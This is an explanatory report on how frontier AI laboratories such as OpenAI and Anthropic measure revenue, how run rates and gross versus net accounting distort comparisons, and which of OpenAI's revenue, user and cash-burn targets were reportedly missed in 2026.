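# Missed revenue targets and valuation pressure at frontier AI laboratories

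## How do AI laboratories count revenue, and what is a missed target?

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, buy computing capacity years ahead based on forecasts of their revenue, and investors use the same forecasts to value them. A laboratory misses a revenue target when its revenue falls below one of those forecasts. The shortfall can make its contracts harder to meet, put pressure on its valuation and perhaps affect its decisions about releases and safety.

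Most of the public evidence concerns two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). Anthropic's figures are more solid because it had to publish a prospectus, which sets out a company's accounts for prospective shareholders, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI was still private at the end of the year, and its numbers mostly come from leaks. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that these leaks often use non-standard measures.

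### How a laboratory earns and spends

Some customers pay a laboratory a fixed monthly subscription. Others, mostly businesses and software developers, pay by usage, measured in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. A good part of this pay-per-use business runs through companies that rent out computing over the internet, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They offer the laboratory's models to their own customers and keep a share of the revenue. OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since 2026.

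The revenue mix differs between companies. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $3.8 billion from pay-per-use customers and $789 million from subscribers, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard. Cloud partners brought in 47% of its sales. OpenAI relies more on ChatGPT subscriptions.

The largest cost is compute, the chips, data centers and power a laboratory uses to train its models and to run them (inference). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

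A company makes an operating loss when running the business costs more than the revenue it brings in. Anthropic's operating loss for that half-year was $693 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its net loss, which also includes accounting charges, was $80.7 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, $72.4 billion of the difference reflects the rising value of notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value because Anthropic had become worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

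Cash burn is a separate measure of how much cash a company uses beyond what its business brings in. Anthropic burned none in those six months. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, put its free cash flow at $3.4 billion, partly because $2.2 billion of staff pay was in shares. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cited.

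### Annualized revenue

Recognized revenue is the sales a company books in a given period under accounting rules. Companies publish it quarterly at most, and private companies need not publish it at all. So the laboratories quote annualized revenue, or the run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, in the simplest version by multiplying one month's sales by 12. Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) gives the example of a firm that sells $1 billion in a month and reports $12 billion annualized. The firm has not received $12 billion, and its sales in the next eleven months may not match the first.

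Anthropic published its formula in the prospectus, and OnlyCFO reproduced the wording. The company multiplies the usage fees of the last 28 days by 13 (which makes 364 days) and adds 12 times the monthly subscription fees in force on the same date. This matches what an unnamed source told Reuters Breakingviews in May. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) posted the Breakingviews passage at the time.

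OpenAI's measure seems to have the same two parts. A Wall Street Journal report of December 2026, which the Hindustan Times carried, describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent product usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, so it is unclear how recent that usage is. What the measure covers may also have changed. In June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the figure then in use excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and other one-off deals, according to Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue*.

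To see how the measure behaves, suppose a laboratory takes in $100 million a month in subscriptions all year. It also takes in $200 million in usage fees every 28 days until the last 28 days of the year, when a few large customers run a one-off job, such as rewriting an old code base, and usage fees reach $300 million.

| | Usage fees, last 28 days | Annualized revenue at year-end | Booked revenue for the year |
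|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $200 million | $3.8 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Year with one strong final period | $300 million | $5.1 billion | about $3.9 billion |

The strong month raises the run rate by 34% but the year's booked revenue by less than 3%. Four weeks later the job is done and the run rate falls back to $3.8 billion. A newspaper could then correctly report that the laboratory had lost a quarter of its annualized revenue, although the only change was that $100 million of sales did not recur.

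Pay-per-use sales carry this risk far more than subscriptions do, and they made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The article also cites analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that Anthropic's month-on-month growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September.

People also mistake run rates for yearly revenue. In April 2026 Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* compared OpenAI's current run rate of about $25 billion with revenue of $21 billion "last year" and put growth for 2026 at 19%. The $21 billion was almost certainly a run rate too. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said that annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, whereas PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's revenue for that year at nearly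 three times Anthropic's, which comes to a little under $14 billion. If both figures were run rates, the 19% was roughly one quarter's growth, which would double the run rate in a year if it continued.

### Gross and net revenue

A laboratory can count sales through a cloud partner as gross or net revenue. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a laboratory's model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes on $80. The laboratory books $100 of sales and $20 of expenses if it counts gross revenue, or $80 of sales if it counts net revenue. It receives $80 either way.

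The choice of method also changes the ratios. If the laboratory spends $30 on inference for that customer, it has $50 left under either method, which is 50% of gross revenue but 62.5% of net revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the laboratory counts the partner's $20 as a sales and marketing expense, as Anthropic does, its gross margin is 70% under the gross method and 62.5% under the net method. The gross method then makes the company look larger and its service more profitable, although it earns the same amount either way.

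Anthropic counts revenue gross, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, citing the accounting professor Francine McKenna. The method depends on the role each company sees itself as playing in the sale, in particular who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic regards itself as the "principal", the party that makes the sale, and the cloud platforms as channels.

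In April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic's run rate, then $30 billion, was inflated by roughly $8 billion. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* noted that a run rate of $22 billion would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which claimed $24 billion to $25 billion.

Anthropic's later filing allows a rough check, and Dresser's figure looks too high. Cloud partners took about $351 million from Anthropic's sales in 2025, which was 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them and under 8 cents of each dollar of total revenue. Their share grew in 2026, but going by the figures in Tom's Hardware, partner fees and marketing together took about 19 cents of each revenue dollar in the first half of the year. Applied to $30 billion, that is at most $5.7 billion, which leaves a net run rate of at least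 $24.3 billion. The check is inexact because the filing gives a six-month average and Dresser was writing about one moment in that period, but it suggests that the two companies were about the same size in April and that neither could fairly claim a clear lead.

### Four things called a target

When a headline has a laboratory "missing" a number, the number may be any of four things.

An internal target is a figure that management sets for itself, and outsiders learn of it only through leaks. A laboratory that misses one has sold less than it planned for when hiring and buying compute, but it has not broken a promise to outsiders. In December, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's November run rate was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

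Guidance is a forecast that a company gives to investors. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026) reported in February, while OpenAI was raising money, that the company forecast more than $280 billion in revenue by 2030. This forecast looks like guidance. Missing it would do more damage than missing an internal target, because people have bought shares at a price based on it.

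Outside forecasts come from analysts or investors. By late 2026, investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's year-end revenue figure to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS. If Anthropic falls short of that, the error is primarily the forecasters', though its share price may still suffer. It is often hard to tell an outside forecast from a company's own target. Reuters had earlier cited sources who expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, without making clear whether the company itself expected this.

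Other figures, such as OpenAI's $70 billion, become benchmarks although no one ever forecast them or aimed for them. Someone passes on a number, several outlets print it, and within a week or two people compare the next number with it.

### The missing $20 billion

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* said this was roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, and warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might not calculate their run rates the same way. On September 29 Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. A source confirmed this to Reuters the same day and said the run rate had risen by more than 70% since the beginning of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*.

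Nine days later, the Financial Times reported, based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors, that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Technology shares fell the same day.

The explanation was the difference between gross and net revenue. Investors wanted a figure for OpenAI that was comparable with Anthropic's, so someone had added partners' gross sales to it. According to Exame's fuller account of the Financial Times story, August's $40 billion already included this adjustment. When OpenAI then told investors that it had grown by more than 70%, people applied that growth to the adjusted figure and got about $70 billion.

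Accounts differ on who made the adjustment. The Financial Times's source attributed it to OpenAI's own investors, but Reuters could not verify that account, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* noted. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. Sources told Mills only that the number came from information shared with investors who had asked for a like-for-like comparison. This matters because OpenAI misled its backers if it presented $70 billion without explaining how it got there, whereas if it did explain, the explanation was lost before the figure reached the press. OpenAI did not comment at the time, but in November Friar said on the record that the company had ended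 the third quarter with close to $50 billion.

OpenAI's recognized revenue supports the $50 billion estimate of its annualized run rate over the $70 billion one. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, cited a source who said the run rate grew 77% in the third quarter. At that growth rate, $50 billion implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June, and $70 billion implies about $40 billion. OpenAI recognized $6.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter, or $26.8 billion over a year, which is close to the first figure and far below the second.

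OpenAI did not miss a target in October. No report describes $70 billion as a goal for September, OpenAI lost no sales between the two announcements, and the growth rate was about the same in both. The difference came from a change in the method of counting. The August comparison also mixed two methods, setting an adjusted $40 billion against an unadjusted $20 billion, so OpenAI's revenue had not doubled since the end of 2025.

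The official explanation leaves the size of the gap puzzling. If cloud partners kept 16 cents of each dollar, as they do with Anthropic, a $20 billion difference would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's entire gross figure. Either partners keep a much larger share of their OpenAI sales or, as Reuters described it, OpenAI's usual measure leaves out some partner sales altogether. The adjustment may also have included more than cloud sales. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that CNBC's source referred to gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Reuters and Axios published no breakdown, so the $70 billion is probably best treated as a rough upper figure, not as what OpenAI would report under Anthropic's rules.

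With that caution, the two companies can be compared on roughly equal terms. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic booked $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, a gap of $4.8 billion. Anthropic's figure falls to about $9.3 billion net of partner fees and marketing, while OpenAI's rises to about $9.4 billion if it is converted to a gross basis in the ratio of 70 to 50. Anthropic leads by $2 billion to $3 billion on either basis, so the published figures ranked the companies correctly but overstated the gap. By the end of September the order is doubtful. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion annualizes to about $67 billion gross or $54 billion net, against roughly $70 billion gross and $50 billion net for OpenAI.

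On October 9, Teleborsa's *OpenAI, rumours* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach or pass $70 billion by the end of the year, up from $50 billion in September. OpenAI had shown the forecast to investors in talks over its latest funding round, according to Sky News Arabia's *أوبن إيه آي تستهدف 70 مليار دولار إيرادات سنوية بنهاية 2026*. OpenAI could therefore miss the $70 billion figure in December, which had not been possible in September.

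## Which targets were missed, and how well established are the reports?

All the missed targets on public record are OpenAI's, because its internal plans have leaked and other laboratories' plans mostly have not. The evidence comes from a handful of original reports. In February 2026 The Information described internal OpenAI financial documents, which The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) summarized. On April 27 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed goals for users and revenue. *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO* (Low, 2026) is a blog repost of that article's text.

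Two more reports followed in the first week of December. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's spending far above its forecast. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that article, also includes new revenue forecasts. Two days later the Journal reported that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was behind plan.

The table includes two revenue forecasts that OpenAI beat or expected to beat, and Anthropic's slowdown, for which no target is public.

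| Reported | Company | Target or forecast | Outcome | Gap | Who says so | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI | 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | 910 million in February | At least 9% short | The Information, later The Wall Street Journal | Called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Adjusted gross margin of 46% in 2025 | 33% | 13 points short | Internal documents, via The Decoder | None reported |
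| February 2026 | OpenAI | Revenue of $13.0 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion | $100 million above | Internal documents, via The Decoder | None reported |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT revenue target for 2025 | Missed | Not reported | Unnamed people, in the Journal | "Prime clickbait" |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Monthly revenue targets, early 2026 | Several missed | Not reported | Unnamed people, in the Journal | "Prime clickbait" |
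| November 2026 | Anthropic | None public | Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% | Unknown | Anthropic's prospectus | Not applicable |
| December 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Cash burn of $25 billion in 2026 | $45 billion expected | 80% over | The Information, from unnamed people | No immediate reply |
| December 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Revenue of $30 billion in 2026 | $35 billion expected | About 16% above | 杨, citing The Information | No immediate reply |
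| December 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Fourth-quarter run-rate outlook, about $62 billion (implied) | $50 billion at the end of November | Nearly 20% short | One unnamed person, in the Journal | Pointed to advertising and cybersecurity sales |

### Users and monthly sales

The missed user goal is the best established of the April claims, because The Information had reported it two months before the Journal did. The shortfall at the deadline was probably larger than 9%, because the 910 million count dates from February, after the deadline. Around that time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that ChatGPT was growing again at 10% a month. At that pace it would have passed one billion users by the end of March. OpenAI had good reason to announce that milestone but still had not done so in late April, so growth had probably slowed again.

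The goal was also very high. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* (2026) calculated that the 900 million weekly users in February were 125% more than a year earlier.

The evidence on monthly revenue is thinner. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Journal that the company had missed "multiple" monthly targets, but the article does not name the months or give amounts. Later accounts changed the claims slightly. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) replaced the monthly targets with a single first-quarter target. City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* reports that OpenAI missed its annual revenue target, whereas the Journal mentioned only ChatGPT's yearly target.

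According to the February documents, OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 was $100 million above forecast, which conflicts with City AM's version but not with the Journal's. Sales to businesses and developers may have made up for a shortfall in ChatGPT revenue, or management may have set ChatGPT a higher target than the forecast assumed.

OpenAI's published results give some idea of how serious the monthly misses were. The company booked $5.7 billion in the first quarter, three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* (2026). To reach its forecast of $30 billion for the year, it then needed to grow by 18% to 19% a quarter. It grew 18% in the second quarter, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. At that rate, its revenue for the year would be just under $30 billion.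 The monthly misses were probably small, or the monthly targets were well above what the yearly forecast required. This is only a rough check, since nobody has published how OpenAI expected its sales to build up over the year.

OpenAI's public replies did not deny the misses. Fortune (2026) wrote that Altman and Friar had called the Journal's claims "ridiculous", but in the Journal's text they applied the word only to suggestions that they were divided over computing capacity or were cutting back on it. OpenAI also said there was "no truth" to the idea of a rift and that its business was "firing on all cylinders". A spokesperson added that the consumer business was showing strength in revenue and that the enterprise business was in the best place it had ever been.

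These replies could all be true even if OpenAI had missed several monthly targets. If it had hit them, it could easily have flatly denied the report. But companies often refuse to discuss internal plans, and a denial would have invited questions about what the targets were. The replies are therefore weak evidence that the report was right.

### Cash burn

OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn has risen every time it has become public. The Decoder put it at about $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in February 2026. By December it was $45 billion. These are forecasts, not targets, but OpenAI gave them to investors, who used them to judge how soon it would need more money.

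The overrun was not apparent in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI burned $3.7 billion, a pace of less than $15 billion a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) relayed The Information's view that the company would not have to raise money soon at this rate, along with the caution that the burn could swing from quarter to quarter. To reach $45 billion for the year, OpenAI would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

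In December, OpenAI also forecast more revenue than it had forecast in February, so weak sales did not cause the overrun. Expected revenue plus cash burn roughly equals the company's planned spending.

| | February 2026 forecast | December 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | $30 billion | $35 billion |
| 2026 cash burn | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 2026 implied spending | $55 billion | $80 billion |
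| 2027 revenue | $62 billion | $105 billion |
| 2027 cash burn | $57 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 implied spending | $119 billion | $145 billion |

The calculation suggests that OpenAI raised its spending plans by about $25 billion in each of the two years. It is approximate because customers do not always pay in the same period that a company books the sale.

OpenAI nonetheless cut its forecast burn for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion, because it now expected $43 billion more revenue that year. That revenue forecast looks optimistic. To book $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need an average run rate more than twice the $50 billion it had in November, when its sales had been flat for two months. If revenue only reached the $62 billion forecast in February and spending did not change, OpenAI would burn about $83 billion.

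The cash-burn figures are among the better established. The February forecast came from internal documents and the first-quarter result from documents that OpenAI had shared with shareholders. The December forecast came from people familiar with the company's finances, but Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the Financial Times separately reported the same 2027 revenue forecast, which OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

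### Did OpenAI expect $62 billion or $70 billion?

In October, OpenAI forecast to investors a year-end run rate of at least $70 billion. The Journal's December article appears to conflict with that forecast. One of its sources said the November run rate of $50 billion was nearly 20% below the company's "internal outlook for the quarter", which implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

Both figures seem to use OpenAI's usual measure, which excludes partners' gross sales. Inc. Russia (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's October report, compares the year-end forecast with about $50 billion at the end of September on the same measure, a rise of about 40% in one quarter. If the forecast had included partners' sales, OpenAI would have been predicting almost no growth from the $70 billion that circulated in September, which did include them. The Journal describes its November figure as roughly unchanged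 from two months earlier, which also fits the usual measure.

The dates probably explain the difference. If OpenAI's run rate had grown from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, it would have been about $62.6 billion at the end of November at a constant growth rate, or $63.3 billion if it had risen by the same amount each month. The actual figure was 20% below the first estimate and 21% below the second, so the $62 billion looks like OpenAI's plan for November on the way to $70 billion in December. The April report described monthly revenue targets, so OpenAI likely had one for November.

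The phrase "for the quarter" could also mean that OpenAI expected $62 billion at the end of December. In that case, OpenAI either lowered its outlook after October or gave investors a higher figure than it used internally. Giving investors a higher figure would be serious for a company raising money, but no report suggests that OpenAI did so.

With one month left, OpenAI was $20 billion short of its year-end forecast and would have had to grow by 40% in December to meet it. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), Friar put its third-quarter growth at 70%, an average of about 19% a month.

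OpenAI's fourth-quarter forecast supports the Journal's account of a stall. According to 杨, OpenAI told investors to expect close to $13 billion of revenue in the quarter, or an average annualized run rate of about $52 billion. Steady growth to a $70 billion run rate would have produced about $15 billion in the quarter. The Information published the $13 billion forecast two days before the Journal's article, so two newsrooms reported much the same thing.

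The size of the miss is less certain than the stall because it depends on one unnamed person's description of an internal document or plan. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the Journal's article. OpenAI did not dispute the figure. It told the Journal that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. It also told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, a figure that does not cover the fourth quarter.

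### Beaten forecasts and a slowdown without a target

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described as a rebound from a period of slower growth. No target for that quarter is public, but in February OpenAI had forecast revenue of $30 billion for the year. By the end of September it had booked $22.4 billion, so it needed another $7.6 billion to reach the forecast, less than it had earned in the third quarter.

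OpenAI was likely to beat its February forecast for 2026 by about $5 billion but miss its October forecast for the end of that year, because the strong third quarter had raised expectations.

Anthropic's first half looks even more successful, but its prospectus gives no past targets to compare the results with. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter.

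Indirect evidence suggests that this growth surprised Anthropic. The company had to buy compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it had expected so much demand, it would presumably have signed more long-term contracts earlier. OpenAI made a similar argument in a memo to investors last spring, claiming that Anthropic's caution looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive", though OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic may instead have expected strong demand and still decided not to risk long contracts, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticized companies that took too much risk on data centers.

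Anthropic's growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. Neither was reported as a missed target. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reported that the two companies were growing at nearly the same rate. The coverage treated this as a recovery at OpenAI and a slowdown at Anthropic because OpenAI had grown by 18% in the previous quarter and Anthropic by 144%.

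### Gaps in the evidence

The April story looks better confirmed than it is because many outlets carried it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) and Chivers's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) both attributed it to the Journal and added no sources of their own on the missed targets. Only the Journal has reported on the monthly revenue targets, relying on people whose names and positions it has not disclosed.

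The sources may have had reasons to talk. According to the Journal, Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, directors were questioning Altman's data-center deals, and Friar doubted that OpenAI was ready to go public in 2026. Someone who wanted more caution would have gained from a story about missed targets. In December OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round, and a prospective investor could have gained from bad news about its sales. These motives may explain why these particular figures came out, but they don't mean the figures are wrong.

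Good results also attract less attention. OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue forecast, and The Decoder reported this in half a sentence of an article about the company's rising cash burn. Monthly targets that OpenAI met in 2026 may have gone unreported.

There is almost nothing to compare OpenAI's missed targets with. Alphabet does not publish separate sales for its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's prospectus does not give its managers' monthly targets, so Anthropic could miss them without outsiders knowing. The record therefore cannot show whether OpenAI misses its targets more often than its competitors do, or whether it sets harder ones.

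## Why do a laboratory's sales surge and stall?

OpenAI's run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter of 2026 and then stayed flat for two months. Subscriptions alone could hardly have caused such a fast change, because subscription revenue changes slowly. Usage fees can jump or drop within weeks, since customers who pay by the token can move their work to a rival in days.

### Subscriptions

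Subscription revenue is the number of subscribers multiplied by the price. If the price stays the same, growth depends on how many people join each month and on churn, the share of subscribers who cancel.

A service with 100 million subscribers that loses 5% of them every month has to win 5 million new ones a month, or 60 million a year, to stay the same size. To grow by 2% in a month, it needs 7 million. The table shows how many subscribers the service would end up with if it kept winning 5 million a month at different cancellation rates.

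| Monthly churn | Subscribers lost in the first month | Subscribers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 million | 167 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 100 million |
| 7% | 7 million | 71 million |

At 7% monthly churn, the service would take about ten months to lose half of those 29 million subscribers, so a rise in churn can do a lot of damage before it shows up clearly in revenue.

ChatGPT is about the size of the invented service. OpenAI told investors in November, when it reported its third-quarter results, that it had about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to e15's *Za ChatGPT platí už 100 milionů lidí. Ztráta OpenAI přesto dál roste*. In February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), it had reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, which was about 6.5% of weekly users at the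 time. So weekly users and the paying share each grew by roughly a third. With 1.2 billion weekly users, each additional percentage point in the paying share adds 12 million subscribers.

That growth may have slowed in the autumn. On December 2 OpenAI said it had "more than 100 million" paid users across consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the figure given to investors describes the end of September, the count barely changed over the next two months, after rising by about 40 million between February and September. Because the figures are rounded, the actual gain over those two months could still be several million.

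OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's churn rate, and there are only indirect signs that people were switching in the spring. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon won the company sympathy among critics of President Trump and helped send Claude briefly to the top of the US App Store. Someone who installs Claude may well keep paying for ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence of cancellations.

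### Usage fees and price cuts

Usage revenue is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the price per token, and both can change quickly. The best public data come from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company that publishes what its customers spend on AI. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the economist Ara Kharazian wrote that companies find it increasingly easy to switch between models, and that businesses had told him customers have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic in contract negotiations. Some large Anthropic customers have committed to a minimum spend over one or more years, according to The Indian Express (2026), but others can reduce their use of Claude.

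Usage can also surge without any new customers. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) noted that a company's workflow can look the same as it did a year ago but use many times as many tokens. It also cited Uber's technology chief, who said the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. A company that has spent its budget has to find more money, use the models less or choose cheaper ones.

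The spending is also concentrated. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms, and engineering teams do 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Because these firms are alike, their spending tends to speed up and slow down together.

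A price cut lowers revenue unless customers buy enough extra tokens. After a 20% cut, the laboratory has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue, and after an 80% cut it has to sell five times as many. Investors have relied on customers buying enough, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use so much more of a cheaper good that they spend more on it in total.

OpenAI cut one model's price by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Spending on tokens at first rose as prices fell. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reported that token spending by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% over August and September. In October it rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price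 per million tokens fell 21% in a month. Businesses must have bought over a quarter more tokens for their spending to rise despite that drop.

Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan told Yeni Şafak that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. That may hold over several years, but a laboratory with a quarterly target needs the extra usage to arrive in the same quarter as the price cut.

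### OpenAI's autumn

OpenAI's recovery began before GPT-6. Gulf News credited it to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a sharper focus on agents. GPT-6 came out in September, users liked it, and sales surged, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

At least part of OpenAI's surge came from customers moving spending away from Anthropic. Ramp's customers spent 13% less on tokens for Anthropic's models in September, while their total token spending hardly changed. Other suppliers must therefore have gained what Anthropic lost, and OpenAI was the most likely one. However, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose only from 39.7% in July to 40.6% in September, which suggests that most of its growth came from existing customers spending more, and they can cut back again without cancelling.

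GPT-6.2 followed on November 17 in two versions, the more capable Astra and the cheaper Sol, which is meant for everyday work. Reviews were mixed. One early tester Forlini quoted "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

OpenAI's own tests were much more favorable. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lower costs help customers but can reduce OpenAI's sales. The new model's token prices were 20% lower, and it used 22% fewer output tokens on one internal benchmark. If a customer's whole bill fell in the same proportion, OpenAI would earn 38% less revenue from the same work, and the customer would have to give the model 60% more work to make up for it. GPT-6.2 could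 therefore have held back usage revenue even among customers who liked it.

A billing error complicated the launch. For most subscribers who used the new models, OpenAI had undercounted how much of their plan's usage allowance they had consumed. Gupta reported in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that, after the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. An allowance that runs out 40% faster covers about 29% less work.

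The error lasted about a week, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. OpenAI did not charge users for the difference and reset everyone's allowance once as an apology. The direct effect on revenue was probably small, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use. During that week, some heavy users presumably did not buy extra credits they would otherwise have needed. After the correction, they had reason to buy credits or a more expensive plan, but also to cancel. One Reddit user suspected that OpenAI was driving customers away because it was short of compute. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the error affected its results.

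### OpenRouter and market share

Anthropic and Google both gained on OpenAI in November, going by data from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers can use several hundred models from different companies. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost from a finance blog that is consistently gloomy about AI companies, describes a Wall Street Journal chart based on the data. Of the money that went to either OpenAI or Anthropic through the platform, OpenAI received about 20% in January, nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, and about 35% by early December.

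Google released its Neon model on November 18, the day after GPT-6.2 came out, and priced it 25% below Claude Opus 5.5. One Sunday soon afterwards, OpenRouter's users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of the two companies' combined revenue there.

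OpenRouter's data cover only purchases made through it, not ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, tokens that businesses buy directly from a laboratory, or sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most customers. If OpenAI's total usage sales had followed the OpenRouter chart, its run rate would probably have fallen in October and November instead of staying flat.

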